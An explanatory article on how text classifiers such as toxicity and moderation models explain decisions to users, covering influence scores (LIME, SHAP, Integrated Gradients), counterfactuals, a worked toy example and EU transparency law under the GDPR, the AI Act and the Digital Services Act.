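# Explaining the decisions of deployed language models to their users: word influence scores, counterfactuals and their limits

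## Text classifiers in use and the explanations their users see

A text classifier is a model that reads a text and returns one of a fixed set of labels, usually with a probability. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort product reviews into positive and negative or pick out abusive comments under a news story. Their output often decides something for the person who wrote the text, who may want to know why. Developers mostly give one of two kinds of explanation. An influence score is a number that measures how much one word contributed to the model's output, and a site can display these scores by highlighting the words. A counterfactual explanation is an edited version of the text, close to the original, for which the model gives a different output.

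Perspective API, a free comment moderation service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores comments for "toxicity", which its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts the service's peak traffic at 500 million requests a day, some of it from the comment systems of publishers such as the New York Times. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. One alternative in current use is OpenAI's moderation endpoint for developers, which is also free and covers thirteen categories of harmful content, such as harassment and self-harm.

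### From a text to a decision

Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline*, a tutorial from a company that hosts open models, follows one sentence through a small sentiment classifier: "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life." A program called a tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "HuggingFace" becomes two tokens and "I've" becomes three. The tokenizer then adds a marker at each end, which brings the total to sixteen tokens, and replaces each token with an integer from a fixed list.

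The model turns each integer into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts each token's vector based on the tokens around it. The final component, the head, reduces the result to one raw score for each label, here −1.56 for negative and 1.61 for positive. To get probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the two, which gives 0.96 for positive and 0.04 for negative.

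Someone has to choose a threshold, the probability above which a classifier's output leads the system to act. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, give the textbook rule of answering yes when the probability exceeds 0.5. Sites that use a classifier choose their own thresholds. Discourse, which makes forum software, documents a Perspective plugin that lets a site set the score at which a commenter sees a warning before posting. The same documentation gives the example of a friendly message containing a swear word. The standard model flags the message at the default threshold, but the "severe toxicity" model lets it through.

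The scores are easy to misread. Many researchers use 0.7 as the threshold for Perspective's score, often without reporting it. Hartmann and colleagues explain that a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten readers would object, or that the comment is 70% as bad as a comment can be. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policies, and warns that they may need to recalibrate when OpenAI upgrades the underlying model.

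So the model only partly explains why a comment was removed. One site can remove a comment with a score of 0.65 while another leaves it up, and analyzing the comment's words won't explain the difference. The way the system prepares the text can also matter. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of an input, so nothing later in a long comment could have affected the result. Hartmann and colleagues note that its documentation didn't mention this limit.

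### Why the model's weights are no answer

During training, a model adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In a simple enough classifier, these weights explain a decision. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a film review with six features, each with its own weight. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum *z* into a probability with the function 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Three positive words contribute 7.5 and two negative words −10. The word "no" contributes −1.2, the pronouns 1.5 and the length of the review 2.9. With a constant of 0.1, the sum is 0.83 and the probability that the review is positive is 0.70.

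Anyone can check this arithmetic and see that the classifier labels the review positive partly because the review is long. Without the contribution from length, the sum would be −2.1 and the probability 0.11.

Nobody can read a neural classifier this way, because no weight in it belongs to a word or to any other property that a person chose. The weights are also the same for every text, and decisions differ because millions of these weights act on different vectors, layer after layer. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) consider giving people a copy of all the weights as the explanation. It would be perfectly accurate, but no audience could understand it. People want a short account of the decision process, the computation that turns this input into this output, and any short account has to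 leave out most of that computation.

### Who is asking

What an explanation can leave out depends on who it is for. When a classifier flags a comment, at least four people might want an explanation: the commenter, the moderator who reviews the flag, the developer who maintains the classifier, and an auditor who checks whether the whole process is fair or lawful.

The commenter may want to contest the decision or to get the next comment through. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) sorts explanations by the questions people ask of a system, and two of its types fit this case well. One explains why the output differs from what the person expected, and the other explains how to change the input to get a different output. A counterfactual nearly answers the second question directly. But people affected by automated decisions also have wider concerns. For *Information That Matters* (2024),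 researchers let people without AI expertise ask questions about such systems and answered them aloud. One topic the researchers single out is the intention behind a system, which neither word scores nor counterfactuals address.

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) timed 25 professional moderators at Snapchat as each judged 2,400 English posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the general policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with tagged spans. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, one tag marks "immigrants" as the target and another marks "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The general rule had no effect on speed. The tags saved 1.34 seconds a post on average, or 7.4%, with no significant change in accuracy. Nine moderators got significantly faster, thirteen stayed about the same and three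 slowed down. All three who slowed down had worked with the tags in their first round.

The tags in that experiment came from human annotators, because the best available model produced them too unreliably. The moderators therefore saw an argument that the post broke the policy, which would have been just as useful to them if the classifier had flagged the post because of a different word. That may be fine for a moderator, but a developer trying to repair the classifier needs to know what affected the score, as does a commenter who suspects that it was based on the wrong thing.

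Auditors look across many decisions. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), they check legal and ethical compliance, including on fairness, safety and privacy. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality this requires can conflict with the simplicity that end users want. One explanation is unlikely to suit all four people. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* points out that researchers often built the available methods to help developers and other researchers inspect models, so their value to everyone else is an open question.

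### One flagged comment, explained twice

In its own early evaluations, Jigsaw found that Perspective's model scored the benign sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic merely because it names an identity. Hartmann and colleagues credit Jigsaw with publishing this failure, which few commercial providers do. Jurafsky and Martin cite similar errors by widely used toxicity classifiers on sentences that mention women or blind people.

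Suppose that a site removes comments that score above 0.7 and that this one scores 0.80. (The failure is real, but the numbers in this example are invented.) With highlights, the commenter would see something like this:

> I am a **gay** man

Behind the bold type are influence scores of perhaps 0.55 for "gay", 0.05 for "man" and close to zero for the rest. With a counterfactual, the commenter would see an edited comment instead:

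> I am a tall man

and a note that this version scores 0.20 and would have stayed up.

The highlight and the counterfactual both point to the same word. The highlight assigns each word a share of the score but doesn't show a version of the comment that would pass. The counterfactual gives one such version, without showing how many others exist or whether "man" played any part. It is useless as advice, even insulting, because the commenter can only follow it by saying something else. But it is excellent grounds for a complaint, since a moderator with no technical training can see the fault at once.

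### One decision or the whole model

Each of these is a local explanation, the term Lyu and colleagues use for an explanation of a model's behaviour on a single input or on inputs very close to it. A global explanation describes how the model works across all the texts it is likely to process. The developer who sees "gay" in bold will want to know whether the word raises the score everywhere or only in this sentence, and an explanation of one comment cannot show that.

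Jurafsky and Martin describe a test in which Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) ran 200 sentiment analysis systems on pairs of sentences that were identical except for a first name, such as Shaniqua or Stephanie. Most of the systems assigned lower sentiment to the sentences with African American names. Each pair works much like a counterfactual for one decision. Together, the pairs support a claim about the model, which an auditor needs but a single commenter cannot easily establish.

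Developers also publish documents that describe a whole model without explaining any individual decision. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes in general terms the data behind one of its moderation models and reports the model's accuracy by category. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the model scores 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model may be biased against some demographic groups. To reduce this bias, it generated training sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which is hateful when the subject is an ethnic group and harmless when it is a black blanket. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier version's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

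All this helps someone decide whether to adopt the model. A person whose post it has just flagged as a threat learns only that the model is weaker on threats than on sexual content. The endpoint's output doesn't show which words led to the flag either. OpenAI lists four fields in it: an overall flag, a flag for each category, a score for each category, and the type of input (text or image) each score applies to. A site that wants to show its users highlights or a counterfactual has to produce them itself with a separate method, which can be wrong about the model.

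### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's decision process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as in an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues (2020) that Lyu and colleagues describe. People often treat attention weights, the internal numbers that set how much a model draws on each token, as a measure of importance. Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while its predictions still depended on gender. The model would have appeared free of gender bias to anyone who inspected its attention weights, and they might have deployed it.

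An explanation can also look wrong and still be accurate. Bold type on "gay" in a harmless sentence reflects a mistake, but the mistake may be the classifier's. If so, the highlight correctly shows which word influenced the decision. Readers cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it or the model is at fault, so the model itself has to be tested.

### A running example: model A

Real classifiers are too large to work through by hand, so the calculations in later sections use a toy one. Model A takes the review "not bad" and gives the probability that it is positive. It returns "positive" only when that probability is above its threshold of 0.5. The table gives its output for the full phrase and for every version with words removed.

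| Text that model A receives | Probability of "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| both words removed | 0.5 | negative |
| "not" | 0.4 | negative |
| "bad" | 0.1 | negative |
| "not bad" | 0.7 | positive |

Model A treats "not bad" as mild praise, as an English speaker would, even though "bad" alone is strong evidence of a negative review and "not" alone is weak evidence of one.

A classifier with one weight for each word, like the one in the film review example, could not reproduce model A's outputs, because it cannot represent the effect of two words appearing together. Its sum with no words would have to be 0 to give a probability of 0.5. It would then need weights of −0.405 for "not" and −2.197 for "bad" to match model A on the single words. For the full phrase, these weights add up to −2.602, which gives a probability of 0.07, while model A gives 0.7.

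## What transparency to users requires, in law and in practice

An automated decision is transparent to the people it affects if they have the information they need to do something about it. They may want to understand the decision, contest it, get a different outcome next time, catch an error or a bias, or judge when to trust the system. Each purpose requires different information, so an explanation that serves one well can be useless for another.

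Suppose a job applicant's covering letter scored too low for an interview. To understand the result, she needs to know roughly which parts of the letter counted and whether they helped or hurt. If a gap in her employment counted against her, she also needs to know whether the employer meant gaps to matter so that she can contest the decision. To do better next time, she needs to know of a change she can honestly make, and she can't honestly remove the gap. If she suspects that the classifier marks women down, she needs results for many applicants. To judge how far to trust the system, she would want to know how often it gets letters like hers wrong, which neither a highlight nor a counterfactual can show.

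BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that people's other rights determine what they need to see. Someone with a right to have errors corrected needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors went into the decision.

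### The argument for explaining decisions word by word

The usual argument for showing people influence scores or counterfactuals is that anyone affected by an automated decision should be able to contest it, and to do that they need to know what drove it. According to this argument, they can learn this from either kind of explanation.

The main problem with the first premise is that some systems, such as spam filters, make an enormous number of decisions. Many of the people a spam filter blocks are spammers, who would be the keenest to appeal and would learn the most from an explanation. The money spent on appeals might also prevent more errors if the company spent it on testing the classifier. These objections are convincing for spam but much less so for a job or a loan, where a single error can do real harm, so the premise still holds for decisions that matter enough to the person. European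 law makes a similar distinction. Its privacy rules on automated decisions apply only when the effects are significant, and its rules on removed posts make an exception for deceptive bulk advertising.

The second premise is open to doubt. The commenter whose post "I am a gay man" disappeared doesn't need to know which word raised the score to ask a moderator to read the comment again, and the moderator will see that it breaks no rule. A fresh decision may even be better than arguing about the old one, because what matters is whether the comment was acceptable.

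This objection mostly holds for short texts that anyone can judge, but not for cases where nobody can tell the right outcome just by looking. A rejected loan applicant who asks for a second opinion without knowing what went wrong cannot correct a mistaken record or supply a missing fact. People also need some information to decide whether a complaint is worth the effort. BEUC cites *Ligue des droits humains*, a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on police decisions, which holds that people need to know enough to decide whether going to court is worthwhile.

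The argument depends most on its third premise, which confuses what caused the decision with what justified it. An influence score measures only causes. It can show that the employment gap lowered the applicant's score by 0.3, but not whether the gap was a good reason to reject her. A person contesting a decision usually wants to argue about whether the reason was good. To do so, they need to know the employer's criteria, the threshold and whether a human looked at the result, as well as the influence score.

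Even so, the cause can be excellent evidence, as it is when the word "gay" raises a toxicity score. But all this depends on the explanation being accurate, and it may not be. There may also be several accurate explanations, which is a particular problem when the company that made the decision also chooses which one to give.

### The GDPR and a ten-euro phone contract

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can still make such decisions if, for example, it needs to do so for a contract or the person has explicitly agreed. In those cases the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in. Breaches may lead to large fines. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), an article on a marketing news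 site, connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine against Uber.

Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice ruled on the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information, or at least by failing to explain properly why it couldn't. The customer asked a second court to enforce the ruling, and that court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide in practice.

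In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union says the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this standard, because it is neither concise nor intelligible to the recipient, and a copy of a classifier's weights would fail for the same reason. According to the law blog Data Protection Report, so would a detailed description of every step in the process. The right to information exists mainly so that people can use their right to contest a decision, and they cannot do that with information they don't understand.

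The words "actually applied" also matter for explanations of text classifiers because they in effect require those explanations to be faithful. A highlight that is merely plausible would not meet that requirement.

The court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people the extent to which a variation in their data would have led to a different result, which is in substance a counterfactual. This works well for a credit score. To use an invented figure, a company might write that the customer would have got the contract with another €200 a month in income. Text has no such scale. A covering letter can vary in countless ways, so the company would have to choose which variation to report. The court did not require counterfactuals, and its suggestion does not rule out influence scores. There is a fair case that these scores show which parts of a text a classifier used, but a weaker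 case that they show how it used them.

How a company should comply when it uses a neural classifier remains unclear. Data Protection Report notes that local or counterfactual explanations of such models may take a lot of time and money to produce and may still be only approximate. It also mentions research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority on explanations of credit decisions, in which people who were told more about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average. This supports the court's view that more disclosure doesn't mean more understanding. But it also complicates the wider argument, because it suggests that even well-meant detail can leave people less able to spot a bad decision.

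Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court rejected this as an automatic reason to refuse an explanation, and it ruled out the Austrian law that treated it that way. A company that wants to withhold information for this reason must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

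The larger gap in the GDPR is that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a recruiter reads the classifier's score and makes a genuine decision about the applicant, the article generally doesn't apply, even if the score swayed the recruiter. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain in a legal opinion for the Austrian government (*Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*) that having a person routinely approve the system's output has never been enough to avoid the article. The person who signs off needs the training and authority to depart from what the system proposes.

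A 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA narrowed the gap. The court held that an agency's automated score can itself count as the decision when another company relies on it decisively. With text classifiers, too, one company often supplies the score and another acts on it. A firm that sells scores for job applications could therefore owe applicants an explanation directly if employers reject nearly everyone below a certain score.

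These rules may change. The European Commission has proposed a separate regulation that would amend the GDPR and other laws. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that the proposal was still before the European Parliament in August.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because its right to an explanation can apply even when a human takes part in the decision. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer (the organisation using an AI system) makes "on the basis of the output" from a high-risk system. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that this includes any use of a system that is by its nature capable of materially influencing the outcome. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of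 the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*.

This comes closer than the GDPR to what the job applicant needs. An explanation of the system's role would show her how much the score mattered to the recruiter, which no analysis of her letter could reveal. The main elements of the decision should include reasons unrelated to the classifier. But the article does not require influence scores or counterfactuals, so a deployer could argue that a clear paragraph of prose is enough.

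The right depends on Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses. Several involve reading text, including filtering job applications, evaluating what students have learned, and classifying emergency calls. Moderating comments on a website is not on the list, so Article 86 gives the commenter in the running example no right to an explanation. A system can also be exempt from the high-risk category if its provider (usually its developer) concludes that it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that this exemption also removes the right to an explanation. But they don't think a deployer can avoid the duty to explain by claiming to have used a high-risk system in a minor way, since deployers could then avoid it whenever they liked.

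In July 2026 the EU amended the Act's timetable through a law known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It did not postpone the right under Article 86, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives that date for the provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives it for the article itself.

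However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, which are in another part of the Act, were postponed. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists them among the rules that apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing before the Omnibus, read the article as requiring a system that counts as high-risk under the classification rules, not merely one whose use appears in Annex III. One could argue instead that the article doesn't depend on those rules, because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list already exists.

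The amended Article 111(2), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, supports the same conclusion more strongly. It covers high-risk systems that are on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027. The Act applies to the organisations that supply and use these systems only if the design changes significantly from that date onward. Any system that makes a decision about someone before that date is already on the market or in use, so on the plain wording Article 86 is in force but has no practical effect until then. A court could still read it more generously, and Data Protection Report notes that a national court has already referred a question about a similar right under the Act to the Court of Justice.

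The same provision will limit the right long after 2027. Cooley, another law firm, explains that the exemption works by type and model. If a company lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling others like it as long as the design doesn't materially change. An employer could go on using an old application filter for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities have less room, since they and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. (The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still uses the old cut-off of 2 August 2026 in its answer about existing systems.)

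Until then, people mostly have to rely on the GDPR. They may have to afterwards too, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC wants official guidelines that would make the new right easier to use. Under them, deployers would offer explanations without waiting for a request, and if they refused to give one, they would have to say why within a fixed time. Consumers who found signs of a breach in an explanation could take it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

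### Reasons for removing a post

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' content to give a user a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts their post as illegal or against its terms. In the statement, the company must identify the restriction, the facts behind it and the law or rule it believes the post broke, and explain why. It must also disclose any use of automated means to detect the post or make the decision, and tell the user how to challenge the decision.

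The duty applies however minor the post, so it covers the commenter, whom the other two laws probably don't. It also distinguishes more clearly than they do between two meanings of "what drove the decision": the rule that justifies the removal and the cause of the classifier's score. The site has to justify the removal under its own rules, whatever caused the score. If it removed "I am a gay man", it would have to state which rule the comment broke, and it would struggle to name one.

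The user may learn very little about the classifier itself. A site can disclose that it used automated means without showing which words raised the score. Article 17 requires the statement to be as precise and specific as is reasonably possible, and useful enough for the user to seek redress. A site that cites its hate speech rule and explains in a sentence how the post broke it can reasonably claim to have complied, though one could argue that a site which already has accurate influence scores should share them. Larger platforms must also run a complaints system in which qualified staff supervise the outcome. Users can therefore get a second reading of their post, which makes word-level detail less necessary.

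Some older evidence suggests that reasons of this general kind change what people do. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million posts on Reddit, where moderators explained some removals and not others. In its regression models, users who received an explanation had lower odds of having a later post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

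That is encouraging if the purpose of transparency is to help users get a different outcome next time. The evidence is weaker than an experiment's, because moderators chose when to explain, and the removals they explained may have differed from the others in ways the study's models didn't capture. The explanations also mostly taught people a community's rules and norms, and didn't show how a classifier had weighed the words of a post. The study therefore supports telling people the rule, but leaves open whether highlighting influential words is useful.

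### What users see, and what developers see

Everyday products tend to give reasons that refer to the whole message or to a rule. Gmail shows a short notice above a message in the spam folder with a reason, such as its similarity to other messages the filters have caught. The recipient sees this notice, but the sender, whose words the filter classified, doesn't. The moderation tools described in the first section let each site decide how much to tell its commenters. A warning like the one in Discourse's plugin gives commenters a chance to rephrase, but it doesn't explain the score that triggered it.

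Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check student essays, highlights the passages that its AI-writing detector attributes to a language model. These highlights resemble influence scores, but each one is a classification of that passage, so it is part of the output that needs explaining. A student accused of using a chatbot can see which paragraphs the detector flagged without knowing what about them led to the flag.

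Influence scores themselves are mostly a tool for developers. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) contacted 94 experts and interviewed fifteen people who work with explanations of language models, ten in industry and five at universities. The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024. The sample is small, so it shows the range of experiences better than how common each one is.

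Every interviewee had used SHAP, LIME or both. These popular methods alter the words of a text and measure how the model's output changes. Six had also used gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. They applied these tools to hate speech, misinformation, signs of depression and matching CVs to jobs. One said the tools had helped show why a model was accepting or rejecting insurance claims.

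Eleven of the fifteen interviewees said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. Interviewees said a useful explanation should reflect what the model actually does and be easy to understand. They had trouble checking whether explanations reflected what the model does, because there are no agreed measures or benchmarks, and human-written explanations to compare against are scarce and expensive. Making explanations easy to understand was also hard, since one that made sense to them could confuse a client. Some also complained that explanations can take too long to compute for a live service, and said their usual methods were infeasible for the largest models.

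People in industry found it hard to work out what rules such as the AI Act required of them, and some wanted a precise specification to build to. The law instead uses words like "meaningful" and "clear". Engineers cannot easily test whether a system meets these standards, even though a judge can apply them to a particular case.

Dhaini and colleagues also found that thirteen of the fifteen interviewees wanted explanations at least partly to justify a model's outputs, often to win the trust of users or clients. Fewer mentioned debugging or accountability. One consultant wanted to "remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients". Clients may well have good reason to feel reassured, but these motives mean that the people producing explanations often have an interest in what the explanations show.

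### When the provider chooses the explanation

In their 2022 paper, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that people usually demand explanations when they are in conflict with whoever made the decision. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to find a fault, while the lender wants to avoid a complaint. Post-hoc explanations are produced by a separate method, such as SHAP or LIME, after the model has given its output, and the lender chooses that method and its settings. In realistic cases, different choices give different explanations of the same decision, and there is generally no accepted fact about which is correct, so the lender can pick the one that suits it.

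Model A, the toy classifier, gives "not bad" a 0.7 probability of being positive. Deleting "bad" lowers the probability to 0.4, so the word seems to have made a positive classification more likely. But adding "bad" to an empty review lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1, so here the word seems to make a positive classification less likely. Both calculations are correct, and both are reasonable ways to measure what a word contributes, so a company could report whichever result it preferred without giving any false numbers.

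A provider can choose which of several honest results to show or, worse, deliberately make an explanation misleading. The person who receives it has little chance of noticing either, because they see only one explanation and usually cannot run the model themselves.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for achieving the transparency that the law is meant to secure, and that other mechanisms would often work better. That seems right for influence scores that a company computes and selects on its own, but less clearly right for counterfactuals. A company can still choose a convenient counterfactual, but an authority with access to the model could test it in seconds by running the edited text and checking whether the output changes. It could also try other edits. The argument is much weaker when the person choosing the explanation has the same interests as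 the person using it, as with a developer who is looking for a bug and gains nothing from a flattering explanation.

A regulator could require all companies to use the same explanation method. It would then have to decide whether the word "bad" counted for or against model A's answer.

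## How a word is given an influence score

Whether "bad" counted for or against model A's answer depends on the comparison used to calculate the score. Some scoring methods need only what Lyu and colleagues call black-box access, which means seeing the model's outputs. Others need white-box access to the numbers inside the model, so a website that gets its toxicity scores from another company's service usually can't use these methods.

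### Leaving a word out

The simplest method is to delete one word, run the classifier again and see how far the output falls. If *f*(*x*) is the output for the full text, the score is

score of word *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without word *i*)

For "not bad", model A's outputs result in a score of 0.7 − 0.1 = +0.6 for "not" and 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3 for "bad". By this measure, both words helped make the review positive.

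The method takes little compute, since a comment of 20 words needs only 21 runs of the model, and it's easy to explain to a commenter. But it can miss the influence of words that have the same effect. If a comment contains two insults and either would be enough for a flag, deleting one changes almost nothing, so both score close to zero. To catch such cases, a method has to delete several words at once.

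### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method of this kind called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It creates many versions of the text by deleting random sets of words, and runs the classifier on each. It then gives each version a weight for how close it is to the original,

weight = *e*^(−*D*²/*σ*²)

where *D* is the distance between the two texts and *σ* sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. Finally, it looks for the simple formula

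*g* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …

that best matches the classifier's outputs on these versions. Each *z* is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't, and each *w* is that word's influence score. "Best" means the smallest total of squared errors, with each error multiplied by the version's weight. To keep the result readable, LIME limits the formula to a fixed number of words. It also treats a text as a bag of words, so deleting "bad" deletes it everywhere it occurs.

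"Not bad" has only four versions, so random sampling is unnecessary. Suppose the full phrase gets a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty review 0.1. The best formula then gives "not" +0.46 and "bad" +0.16. If all four versions get the same weight instead, the scores are +0.25 and −0.05. The person running LIME chooses *σ*, and here that choice determines whether the score for "bad" is positive or negative.

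The formula also fits poorly. With equal weights, it misses model A's output by 0.175 on every version, because no sum of separate word scores can reproduce the table. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may not be faithful when the model is far from linear even close to the text, and they suggest measuring the error and showing it to the user. On longer texts, random sampling can also make the scores differ between runs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

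LIME can still reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The influential words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which the accuracy figure did not reveal.

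### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on it, with words or other features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. The idea is to start with no words and add them one at a time, noting how much the output changes when each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order of arrival:

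*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of words, *S* is a set of words that doesn't include word *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the words in *S* are present. The sum runs over all such sets. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*.

For model A there are two orders:

| Order of arrival | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
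|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.7 − 0.1 = +0.6 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average | **+0.25** | **−0.05** |

So "bad" has a score of +0.3 by the leave-one-out method and −0.05 as a Shapley value, and both calculations are correct. Leaving "bad" out measures its effect only when "not" is already there. The Shapley value averages that effect, +0.3, with the effect of adding "bad" first, −0.4.

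The right score depends on its use. A reviewer who saw −0.05 might delete "bad" to make the review more positive, but the probability would fall to 0.4 and the label would change to negative. The +0.3 score is therefore the better guide for planning an edit. But a developer who saw only +0.3 might never learn that model A treats "bad" alone as strong evidence of a negative review.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, because each word can be kept or removed, which gives a 20-word comment 1,048,576 versions. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if the versions are weighted differently. Their Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to the full text and the empty one, which forces the formula to match the model exactly on both. A developer can then estimate the scores from a sample of the other versions.

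### Completeness

Model A's Shapley values add up to 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2, which is the output for "not bad" minus the output for the empty review, 0.7 − 0.5. This property is called completeness:

sum of all scores = *f*(*x*) − *f*(baseline)

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's output with all the words and its output with none. Leaving out one word at a time gives a total of 0.9 for model A, because each of the two words gets full credit for their combined effect.

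Completeness matters most when a site presents scores as shares of a result. The comment "I am a gay man" has a toxicity score of 0.80, but its word scores add up to only 0.60 (0.55 for "gay" and 0.05 for "man"). If the word scores are complete, the baseline must have scored about 0.20. Someone who saw the highlights might assume that the words account for the whole 0.80.

Completeness does little to determine the individual scores. Scores of +0.2 for "not" and 0 for "bad" would also be complete, as would +10 and −9.8. Lundberg and Lee therefore add two requirements. A missing feature must score zero, and a word's score must not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present. They prove that only Shapley values meet all three requirements, but the proof assumes that a method of removing words has already been chosen. In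 *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove for a broad class of methods that completeness doesn't make scores a reliable guide to editing the text either.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A developer with white-box access can compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as a token's vector changes. It is quick to compute, but it can be close to zero for a word that mattered a lot. For example, if a comment is so abusive that the classifier is certain, a slight change to any one insult's vector will barely affect the output.

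Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients to solve this problem. The method starts from a baseline *x*′ and moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, adding up the gradients along the way:

score of *xᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*

The number *α* goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Each *xᵢ* is one number in a token's vector, so a developer usually adds up the results across the vector to get one score per token. The computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. Because the scores are complete, a developer can check that they add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, and add more steps if they don't.

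Model A is only a table, so using gradients on it requires an assumption about what happens between the entries. Let *n* and *b* be the strengths of "not" and "bad", from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The simplest formula that matches all four entries is

*f* = 0.5 − 0.1*n* − 0.4*b* + 0.7*nb*

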